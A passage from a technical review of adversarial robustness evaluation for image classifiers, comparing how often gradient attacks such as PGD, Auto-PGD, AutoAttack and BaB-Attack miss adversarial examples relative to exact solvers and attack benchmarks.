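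One correction addressed near-zero losses, which leave the attack without a useful gradient. It produced a larger loss by aiming for the second most likely class, as in a targeted attack. The other correction addressed the jumps in slope where ReLU units switch on or off. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small change to the image would switch it on. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, but used the original network to check whether an attack had succeeded.

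Combining their results with the solver's error rates gives these missed shares. They are ranges because the solver left a few images undecided:

| Network | Radius ε | Ordinary PGD | PGD with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.3 | 24% | 11–12% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 15–18% | 10–12% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18–23% | 3–10% |

The corrections therefore recovered about half of the misses on the large MNIST network. Lee and Chandrakasan found that jumps in slope were the main source of error on MNIST, while near-zero losses were the main source on CIFAR-10. Since every network in the table used certified training, the shares may differ for networks trained in other ways.

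Lee and Chandrakasan also trained their own small MNIST network for ε = 0.4, using the same architecture and method as Tjeng and colleagues. The exact robust accuracy was 52.40%, compared with 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% with the corrections. They concluded that the remaining 1.69-point gap has another cause, or that better corrections exist. Local optima are an obvious candidate, but their experiment did not test for them directly.

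### How a small distance gap can hide many misses

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which vulnerable images PGD misses. They grouped the images by minimum distortion, in steps of 0.01, and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each group from a single random start. It almost always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε.

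They had expected some decline. With one random start, PGD succeeds only if the start lies in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, adversarial examples are likely to fill more of the ball, and the basins leading to them are probably larger. But when it is close to the edge of the ball, the adversarial region may be a tiny corner, like the one containing the "two" that Gowal and colleagues found. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a random start succeeds 20% of the time when ε is just above the minimum distortion, and always once ε exceeds twice the minimum.

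The position of the nearest adversarial example only partly explains how often PGD succeeds. At the same minimum distortion, PGD was less successful against networks trained for a larger radius. Based on the size of the ball alone, we would expect the opposite, since an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05 is much farther from the edge when ε is 0.4 than when it is 0.1. Training for a larger radius seems to have made the loss surface itself harder to search.

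The average distance gap is a poor measure of how many images an attack misses, because misses cluster near the edge of the ball. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and a network has 100 vulnerable images, 80 with a minimum distortion of 0.05 and 20 with a minimum distortion of 0.098. An attack that always overshoots the minimum by 3% reaches 0.0515 and about 0.101. It succeeds on the first 80 images but misses the other 20, because 0.101 is outside the ball. An attack that overshoots by 50% on the first 80 images and is exact on the rest reaches 0.075 and 0.098, so it misses none, even though its average gap is 40%.

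A formula makes the connection more general. Let F(r) be the share of correctly classified inputs whose minimum distortion is at most r, and suppose that an attack overshoots every distance by a fraction g. It succeeds only when the minimum distortion is at most ε/(1 + g), so

missed share = 1 − F(ε/(1 + g)) / F(ε)

If the minimum distortions of vulnerable inputs are spread evenly between 0 and ε, the missed share is g/(1 + g). An overshoot of 4.09%, the MNIST average in UG100, would make an attack miss 3.9% of vulnerable inputs. If F(r) is instead proportional to r¹⁰, half of the vulnerable inputs are in the outermost 7% of the radius, and the same overshoot would make the attack miss 33%.

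A missed share of 43% corresponds to an overshoot of about 75% if the distances are evenly spread, but to less than 6% if they are concentrated near the edge. The results of Tjeng and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Marro and Lombardi, although the spread of distances may not be why they differ. The studies used different networks and attacks, and real attacks overshoot by different amounts on different images. PGD with a fixed radius also doesn't search for the nearest adversarial example, so its overshoot can't be observed directly.

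Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius. The network would look robust to PGD but remain vulnerable. A training method could also have this effect unintentionally if it pushed many adversarial examples almost to the edge but not past it. PGD would then be less reliable at the radius where testers usually apply it.

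### A toy model with a known optimum

For some simple models, a formula gives the best perturbation without a solver. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) compares PGD with such a formula. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. Changing one feature then partly changes others, and an attacker can exploit this interference.

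Their model receives evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. It compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and then calculates a score for each class. Both steps are linear. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and vⱼ and vₖ are the weights that turn the m numbers into scores for classes j and k, the score of class k minus that of class j changes by

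(vₖ − vⱼ)ᵀWδ

when the attacker adds a perturbation δ. For a given ℓ2 length, this change is greatest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ).

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps from five random starts within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2. They compared each successful perturbation with the formula's direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

| Classes (k) | Dimensions (m) | Average cosine | Share of the greatest possible change |
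|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 97% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 92% |

Because the scores are linear, the last column follows from the cosine when both perturbations have the same length. PGD's perturbation must therefore be about 3%, 4% or 9% longer than the optimal one to change the score difference by the same amount. Random directions had an average cosine of 0.00, so PGD was finding the right pattern.

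Stevinson and colleagues designed the experiment to show that attacks exploit superposition. It is only a weak test of whether PGD avoids bad optima, because for a fixed pair of classes the score difference is linear and has a single best point in the ball, so PGD has no other local optimum to get stuck in. The remaining shortfall may come from the loss. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy, which depends on every class's score, whereas the formula uses only two. The lower cosine with 90 classes fits this explanation, but Stevinson and colleagues did not test it.

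The cosines also cover only successful attacks, so they leave out vulnerable inputs that PGD missed. An attack could align almost perfectly with the best direction for one wrong class even when another class was easier to reach. Stevinson and colleagues also studied vision transformers, which are nonlinear and have no comparable formula for the optimum. There they measured whether attacks followed the pattern of interference between classes, which does not show how close the attacks came to the best perturbation.

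### The limits of scale

Exact distance comparisons are limited to small networks, but counting an attack's misses can be easier. A verifier confirms a miss when it finds an adversarial example in a ball where the attack failed. The verifiers from the 2026 competition can do this on much larger networks than those in UG100. However, to calculate the share of vulnerable images that the attack misses, a tester also needs to know how many of the undecided images are vulnerable.

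A solver that runs out of time can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. Tjeng and colleagues tested their method with three optimisation programs on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. With Gurobi, a commercial program, it found the exact error of 4.38%. With GLPK, a free one, it found errors for only 3.50% of the images, compared with PGD's 4.11%, and left almost 4% undecided. Counting the undecided images as robust would wrongly suggest that PGD had found too many adversarial examples.

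Replacing the exact solver with a faster, incomplete verifier leaves the size of PGD's error uncertain. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* compared the distances that PGD found with the largest distances that several such verifiers could prove safe. On ten MNIST images, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the verified ones for networks trained normally or adversarially. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times as large. If PGD finds an adversarial example at 0.06 and the verifier proves that there is none within 0.02, PGD's distance could be exact or nearly three times the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi rejected incomplete verifiers for UG100 because of this uncertainty.

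The gap between an attack's upper bound and a verifier's lower bound often comes from the verifier. In tests by Tjeng and colleagues, the lower bounds from incomplete verifiers were less than half the true minimum distortion, so the two bounds can differ by a factor of two even when the attack finds that minimum.

On large networks, researchers can still show that one attack falls short by finding a better one. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, did this for ReLU networks with up to 2.8 million units. Like the exact methods, their attack solves the problem within one linear region of the network at a time, but it searches only a few hundred regions:

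1. It starts from an adversarial example and picks random points close to it.
2. For each point, it identifies the linear region that contains the point, skipping regions it has already searched.
3. It finds the nearest adversarial example in that region and, if this is closer to the original image than the best so far, continues from there.

Searching neighboring regions works because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a nearer adversarial example often lies just across the border. Croce and colleagues found that the new attack was usually at least as good as the best of PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm. The established attacks overestimated robustness most on networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and on networks with certified training, sometimes by a large margin. These differences are lower bounds on how far the established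 attacks fall short of the optimum, because the new attack may also have missed the nearest adversarial example.

More recent work on large networks has the same limitation. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared the distances found by attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with the shortest distance that any attack in a large pool had found for each image. An attack that always matches this shortest distance gets a perfect score, even if every attack in the pool missed a closer adversarial example. The 2017 results suggest this could happen, since the same images were difficult for several target classes, although that experiment used only one attack.

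Researchers can also build networks whose exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is known in advance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes ways to do this and to generate unlimited test problems that are robust by construction. The experiments tested verifiers and uncovered a serious bug in a popular one. The verifier sometimes reported that there was no adversarial example even when the radius was larger than the known distance, so one had to exist. The bug was in how it handled conditions joined by "or", such as "class 2 or class 3 scores higher than class 1", and its developers have since fixed it.

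This kind of bug could make a gradient attack look better than it is. If the attack and the verifier both miss an adversarial example, the study counts the image as robust, and the missed share leaves out the attack's failure. Networks with a known answer avoid this risk and could also be used to test attacks. But their loss surfaces may be very different from those of trained networks, so an attack's gap on them might not match its gap on trained networks.

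## Whether more iterations, restarts or better steps close the gap

When a gradient attack misses an adversarial example, whether more computing time helps depends on why the attack failed. More steps can let the attack converge if it stopped too early, smaller steps can stop it from cycling between the same points, and more starts can find an example that is reachable only from a small region. None of these changes corrects a loss that ranks some non-adversarial points above adversarial ones.

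### More iterations

Gradient attacks often stop when more steps would still raise the loss. AutoAttack runs its gradient attacks for 100 steps by default. Liang and colleagues ran one of them, Auto-PGD, for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Many runs reached their highest loss well after step 100. The number of steps needed varied greatly between images, and some runs may have needed more than even these longer limits allowed.

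They then tried a slower solver that stops only when its solution is nearly stationary and inside the ball, or when it reaches a generous step limit. The table gives the robust accuracy measured by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, by Auto-PGD when a second run with the margin as its loss is added, and by all these runs together with the new solver's:

| Data and radius | Cross-entropy only | Both losses | New solver added |
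|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.81% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ2, 4.7 | 42.44% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 46.78% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

The new solver lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while the second loss lowered it by 0.9 to 2.1 points. So the loss could often have risen further after Auto-PGD stopped, but the extra rise seldom changed the prediction. The ℓ2 results are the better test because the new solver worked badly in the ℓ∞ ball with cross-entropy, where it left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 88.71%.

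Doldo and colleagues similarly found that raising PGD's limit from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The median successful attack took two or three steps on every model they tested. A few images needed far more, so a high limit still has some use.

Cutting the number of steps weakens the attack more, though still only slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and dropped one of its four attacks to save computation. Its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the published AutoAttack scores for the same models.

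### Strong and balanced budgets

Marro and Lombardi compared two groups of settings for the full pool of attacks in UG100, where the exact minimum distances are known. The "strong" settings favoured close adversarial examples over speed. With the "balanced" settings, the attacks finished in about eight hours on a six-core desktop computer with one graphics card.

| Dataset | Settings | Average overshoot | Cases within 1/255 of the minimum |
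|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Strong | 4.09% | 79.8% |
| MNIST | Balanced | 4.65% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 2.21% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Balanced | 2.04% | 98.7% |

On MNIST, the slower settings removed only about an eighth of the overshoot, and on CIFAR-10 they did slightly worse than the faster ones. Extra steps alone could not make the results worse, because the pool keeps the nearest adversarial example it finds, so either the two settings differ in other ways or the difference is noise. On both datasets, most of the overshoot remained after a large increase in effort, as one would expect if many runs had already settled in the wrong basin.

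The distances found with the two budgets also predicted the true distances almost equally well. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that a larger budget does not necessarily make attacks more predictable, but they call for further tests.

### Detecting cycles

More iterations cannot help once plain PGD returns to a point it has already visited. Doldo and colleagues' method detects this with little extra computation. After each step, it takes the dot product of the perturbation with a fixed random vector and stores a fingerprint of the result. Two different perturbations are very unlikely to share a fingerprint, so the attack stops on that image if a fingerprint repeats.

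They tested this on twelve robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Their ordinary PGD already stopped as soon as it succeeded, so all the savings came from images that it failed to break:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.7% to 96% |

Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all twelve models. On eight of them, cycle detection cut the number of steps by about 90% or more, including one ImageNet model where the total fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. On two CIFAR-100 models it saved only 1.7% of steps, because PGD rarely returned to an earlier point within the step limit, and checking for repeats made those runs up to 2% slower.

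Cycle detection does not strengthen an attack by itself, but it saves computation that can go to restarts, which might. Doldo and colleagues also tried jumping to a new random start whenever a run began to repeat, with a total of 500 steps per image. Compared with stopping at the first repeat, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models, and on two of them the attack did marginally worse.

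### Steps that shrink when progress stalls

Changing the step size can break a cycle instead of merely detecting it. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts its own steps so that the tester has to choose only their number. It works as follows:

1. The first step has length 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ box.
2. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
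3. At a checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then, provided that it did not halve the step size at that checkpoint.
4. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

Each move also includes momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new step. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the ball with large steps, and later checkpoints come closer together as it refines its best point.

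The earlier loss −|δ − 0.33| shows how halving the step size helps. With a fixed step of 0.1, PGD alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, so only half of its steps raise the loss. Auto-PGD's rule would halve the step to 0.05 and resume from 0.3. Ignoring momentum, the run then alternates between 0.35 and 0.30. Halving the step again, to 0.025, moves it from 0.35 to 0.325, within 0.005 of the peak.

Halving the step size does not help a run in the wrong basin. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 1, Auto-PGD's first step from δ = 0 goes to the right-hand end of the interval. That is the best point the run reaches, so it resumes from there after every halving.

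Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, allowing every attack the same number of steps. The versions used three step sizes, with and without momentum. The table gives the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest:

| Loss | PGD with fixed steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
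| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change its value. This avoids the vanishing gradients described earlier.

Better steps lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than four points, even with fixed steps. Some of these models had masked gradients, which make cross-entropy work poorly, so changing the loss may help less on models without them.

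Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is stronger than plain PGD. On a CIFAR-10 model that Yair Carmon and colleagues published in 2019, they measured a robust accuracy of 69.35% with Auto-PGD and 62.02% with plain PGD. But Croce and Hein had obtained 61.74% on the same model with Auto-PGD, using the same loss and fewer steps. A longer run of the same attack should not do almost eight points worse, so the 69.35% figure probably reflects a problem with the set-up. Doldo and colleagues' comparison was close on three of the seven models, and neither attack was consistently better on those.

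### More starts and more varied starts

Random restarts are the obvious fix when an attack starts in a bad basin. If the basins that lead to adversarial examples fill a fraction p of the ball, a tester needs about 3/p independent starts for a 95% chance of starting in one.

Running one attack with many restarts can add little over running a varied set of attacks. Chongli Qin and colleagues tested their 2019 CIFAR-10 model using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts and 200 steps, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The restarts let a single kind of attack match the set, but they took far more computation.

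Random starts also vary less than they appear to, because the network's output is nearly the same for all the starting images. For example, if a score is linear in 784 pixels with weights of equal size, a uniformly random start typically changes it by about 2% of the maximum change the ℓ∞ ball allows, since most of the pixel changes cancel out.

Output-diversified sampling, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Yusuke Tashiro and others, picks starting images that get varied scores from the network. It draws a random weight for each class and takes a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores. PGD then starts from the resulting image. The network might give one starting image a high score for "cat" and another a high score for "truck".

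Such a start can lead the attack uphill first. In the one-dimensional example, a draw that favours the true class moves the run from δ = 0 towards the ridge at −0.5. If the last step crosses the ridge, PGD then descends to the adversarial example on the other side. This depends on luck, and the attack can still miss a basin that lies in a direction unrelated to the scores at the starting image.

### A loss that matches the goal

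No number of steps or restarts will help if the loss is higher at a correctly classified point than at an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues constructed their three-class example by hand, but *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives one from a trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. One perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong class with 20%, so the prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.196. Another leaves the true class with 35% but gives a wrong class 57%, so the prediction is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 1.057.

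They also measured how often PGD failed in this way. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares scores directly, broke between 190 and 202 images that PGD had missed, about 2% of the test set. PGD's failed perturbations for these images had a higher cross-entropy on average than the successful ones, so a better search for the highest cross-entropy might not have recovered any of the images.

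A margin-based loss corrects the objective, but the search can still go wrong because the highest-scoring wrong class may change from step to step. Multi-targeted PGD avoids this by running a separate attack for each wrong class, raising that class's score relative to the true class's. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds. The number of runs grows with the number of classes, so implementations for datasets with many classes often try only the most promising ones.

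Croce and Hein compared an untargeted version of Auto-PGD, run from five random starts, with a version that made one run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Both used DLR losses. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. Some of the differences on CIFAR-10 were large:

| Model | Untargeted, five starts | Nine targets |
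|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Kim and Wang, 2020 | 48.41% | 35.93% |

The targeted version had nine runs instead of five, which may explain some of the smaller gains, but a 12-point difference is harder to attribute to the extra runs. On MNIST, the targeted version did worse than the untargeted one on six of nine models, so targeting does not always make the attack stronger.

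Targeted attacks can also get stuck. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a run in which the highest score alternated between two classes other than the target. The loss pushed down whichever score was higher, the other rose, and the target never took the lead. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack switched back to the same predicted class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images, at some radius.

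Their minimal-difference loss adds up every lead over the target t:

Σ max(zᵢ + τ − zₜ, 0)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, and τ is a tiny constant that breaks ties. Suppose the target scores 2.0 and two other classes score 2.5 and 2.4. The older loss counts only the larger lead, 0.5. The new loss adds both leads, giving about 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so lowering it reduces both at once. Classes that score below the target contribute nothing. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more targeted adversarial examples than with the older ones, depending on the model and dataset.

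Lin and colleagues then removed the projection as well. Their attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, can leave the ball during the search, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of each pixel's excess. The attack gradually tightens the limit on the perturbation until it fits within the ball. In principle, this lets a run go around an obstacle that would have trapped it at the edge. The attack found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the minimal-difference loss. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because Lin and colleagues tuned its starting limit for each defence, while Auto-PGD needs no tuning.

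On one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 16/255, the new attack broke an average of 199 images per 10,000 that Auto-PGD with the same loss missed, but it missed 165 that Auto-PGD broke, for a net gain of only 34. An attack can therefore break more images on average and still be a poor substitute for a weaker one. Different random starts of the same attack also broke slightly different sets of images.

### A recent attack and the leaderboard

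Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), changes its loss during the run. It first lowers the probability of the true class. It then increases the strongest wrong class's lead over the true class while lowering the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on, which shifts probability towards that wrong class. A 100-step run goes through five such stages twice, with ten steps in each.

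They tested it on networks that they trained with four adversarial training methods. These are the average success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 500 steps in total for each attack:

| Attack | ResNet-34 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| SDM | 54.3% | 56.6% |

SDM leads Auto-PGD by more than four points, but the 2016 Carlini–Wagner attack already achieves well over half of SDM's gain over PGD. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from no longer using cross-entropy. SDM's lead over Auto-PGD also disappears in large balls. On the one CIFAR-10 network with results reported at several radii, Auto-PGD broke slightly more images than SDM from ε = 16/255 upwards.

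The improvement over AutoAttack is smaller. Liu and colleagues describe SDM's performance as comparable to AutoAttack's and report that combining the two is stronger than either. But they attacked their own networks rather than the leading models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, so their results do not show how far a stronger attack would lower the leaders' scores. Doldo and colleagues did attack RobustBench models, but their results do not show this either, because they designed their version of PGD to save computation rather than to beat AutoAttack. It came within one point of the leaderboard's scores on all but one of five ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100.

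### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest adversarial example by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary with a flat surface. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes to random square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

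Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models in 2020. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. These are the robust accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
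| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack accounted for most of the success. On MNIST, random search beat both versions of Auto-PGD and was at least as strong as every gradient attack on all nine models tested. Local optima are a plausible reason, since a random change to a patch can jump across a ridge that a gradient step would not cross. However, masked gradients would produce the same result.

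One of the MNIST models has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, which limits how many vulnerable images the attacks could have missed. The model classified 98.38% of unperturbed images correctly, and its certified robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 93.32%. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 94.88%, and the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 93.96%. Between 442 and 506 of the 10,000 test images were therefore correctly classified but vulnerable. Targeted Auto-PGD missed 21% to 31% of them, while AutoAttack missed at most 13%. Almost all of this improvement came from Square Attack, which alone reduced accuracy to 93.97%.

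### Searching through activation patterns

All these attacks search the space of images, where a ridge in the loss can keep a run from reaching an adversarial example. BaB-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, instead searches the activation patterns of a ReLU network, using a branch-and-bound method adapted from exact solvers.

The attack starts with a pool of near misses from output-diversified PGD, which are images in the ball that each have a small positive margin and a different activation pattern. The attack then combines three kinds of search.

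**Beam search** works from the top of the tree down. Each round fixes the states of eight more units, which splits each remaining region into 2⁸ = 256 smaller ones. The attack discards the regions that α,β-CROWN proves safe and keeps a random sample of the others, favouring those with the most negative bounds on the margin. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising regions, where many units are already fixed.

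Diving shrinks these problems further. If a unit is on in every near miss in the pool, the attack fixes it as on, on the assumption that it is also on in an adversarial example. The solver then determines the remaining units. If the assumption is wrong, the solver searches a region that contains no adversarial example.

**Neighbourhood search** is a bottom-up method that starts from the activation pattern of one near miss. It frees the units whose states differ across the pool and keeps the others fixed. The solver then searches the settings of the free units for the lowest margin. If the result is still correctly classified, it goes into the pool.

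The earlier margin with ten inputs shows how neighbourhood search can escape a local optimum. The adversarial example has all ten coordinates at the left end. Suppose the pool holds two near misses, each with a margin of 0.4 and nine coordinates on the left. One has its first coordinate on the right, and the other has its second. PGD cannot improve either, because moving the remaining coordinate to the left would raise the margin before lowering it. The near misses agree on the units for the other eight coordinates but disagree on those for the first two. Freeing the units they disagree on lets the solver put both coordinates on the left, and the margin falls to −0.1.

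When BaB-Attack fails, that doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the beam search keeps only a sample of regions and diving relies on a guess. The search could in principle become exact by returning to the regions it skipped, but Zhang and colleagues note that this would often take an infeasible amount of time and memory.

### What survived the standard attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that other attacks had failed to break and that α,β-CROWN could not prove robust. For those earlier attacks, they ran multi-targeted PGD with and without output-diversified starts, using 1,000 steps and 500 restarts for each version, and then ran AutoAttack.

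On two of the eight networks, the standard attacks closed the gap completely or to within one image. Both were CIFAR-10 networks with certified training that Tjeng and colleagues had studied, one small and convolutional, the other residual. The attacks broke 1,071 images on the small network, and the verifier proved all the other correctly classified images robust. On the residual network, the attacks broke 463 images, and one remained undecided. Ordinary PGD had missed between 15% and 23% of the vulnerable images on these networks. The standard attacks used more steps, more starts, more targets and different losses all at once, so the result does not show which of these changes mattered.

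The other six networks, most of them adversarially trained, left 3,200 images undecided. Zhang and colleagues gave BaB-Attack and a general mixed-integer solver up to an hour for each:

| Network | Radius ε | Broken by standard attacks | Undecided | Then broken by the solver | Then broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
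| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | | 13,430 | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

The 88 new adversarial examples prove that even 500 restarts of 1,000 steps can miss adversarial examples that exist. More restarts or steps would probably have found few of the 88. A version of AutoAttack that used more compute broke only two of the 3,200 images, and FAB with more restarts broke none. Square Attack, with more tries and 20 restarts, broke seven.

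BaB-Attack still relied heavily on gradient attacks. On MNIST network B, verifier-guided beam search found adversarial examples for six images alone and ten with diving. Beam search with neighbourhood search instead of diving succeeded on 31, and all three methods together succeeded on 32. Most of the successes on this network therefore depended on searching around near misses, many of which came from PGD. For these images, PGD had apparently reached activation patterns close to those of an adversarial example but could not find the example itself.

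The attack also found lower margins than the standard attacks on many of the 3,112 images that no attack broke. On those images, the gradient runs had not reached the lowest margin in the ball, even if no adversarial example existed. Whether this matters for robust accuracy depends on how many of the 3,112 are vulnerable, which is unknown. The standard attacks missed 88 of 13,518 vulnerable images (0.7%) if none of them are, and 3,200 of 16,630 (19%) if all of them are.

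BaB-Attack took an average of 36 to 167 seconds for each image it broke, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the mixed-integer solver. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks fail to break, and only for networks small enough for verifiers to handle.

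## Judging an attack when the optimum cannot be computed

When a network is too large for an exact solver, a tester can compare an attack with other attacks, with a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, or with an adversarial example planted in advance. The tester can also check the attack's run for signs of failure. Comparing attacks usually takes the least work, but it cannot reveal an adversarial example that all of them miss.

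### The best result of a pool of attacks

AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the radius ε. Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack can break only at a greater distance. An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example gives the whole curve at once. For attacks that need a fixed radius, such as PGD, AttackBench searches for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds on each input.

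The benchmark runs every attack on the same inputs and keeps the shortest distance for each input. Scionis and colleagues call the curve drawn from these distances the attack frontier. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest radius at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier.

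Suppose two attacks find adversarial examples for three correctly classified images at these distances, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area up to ε₀ = 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4.00 | 86% |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 | 71% |
| Frontier | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.67 | 100% |

Each image adds a third to the curve's height up to the distance at which the attack succeeds, so the area under the curve is the average distance, with anything above 6 counted as 6. For attack A, the area is (1 + 5 + 6)/3 = 4, and the score is (6 − 4)/(6 − 3.67) = 86%.

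Attack A's poor result on image 3 doesn't lower its score, because the calculation stops at ε₀. An attack with distances of 1, 4 and 9 would score 100%. The ranking also depends on which images are used. If we add a fourth image that both attacks break only at a distance of 30, ε₀ rises to 30 and the ranking reverses, with attack A scoring 95% and attack B 97%. An attack can also score close to 100% despite large errors on individual inputs. Attack B gets 97% even though its distance on image 1 is three times attack A's.

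A more serious problem arises when all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples. Suppose the true minimum distances for the three images are 1, 2 and 3, but neither attack reaches the basins that contain the nearest adversarial examples for images 2 and 3, and the frontier is 1, 4 and 6. An attack that matched the frontier on every image would score 100%, even though two of its distances would be twice the true minimum. At a radius of 3, the measured robust accuracy would be 67%, when the true figure is zero. Adding more attacks helps only if at least one of them searches differently enough to find what the others miss.

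### A low score from a default setting

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench's results for 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. AttackBench allows each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. This is enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

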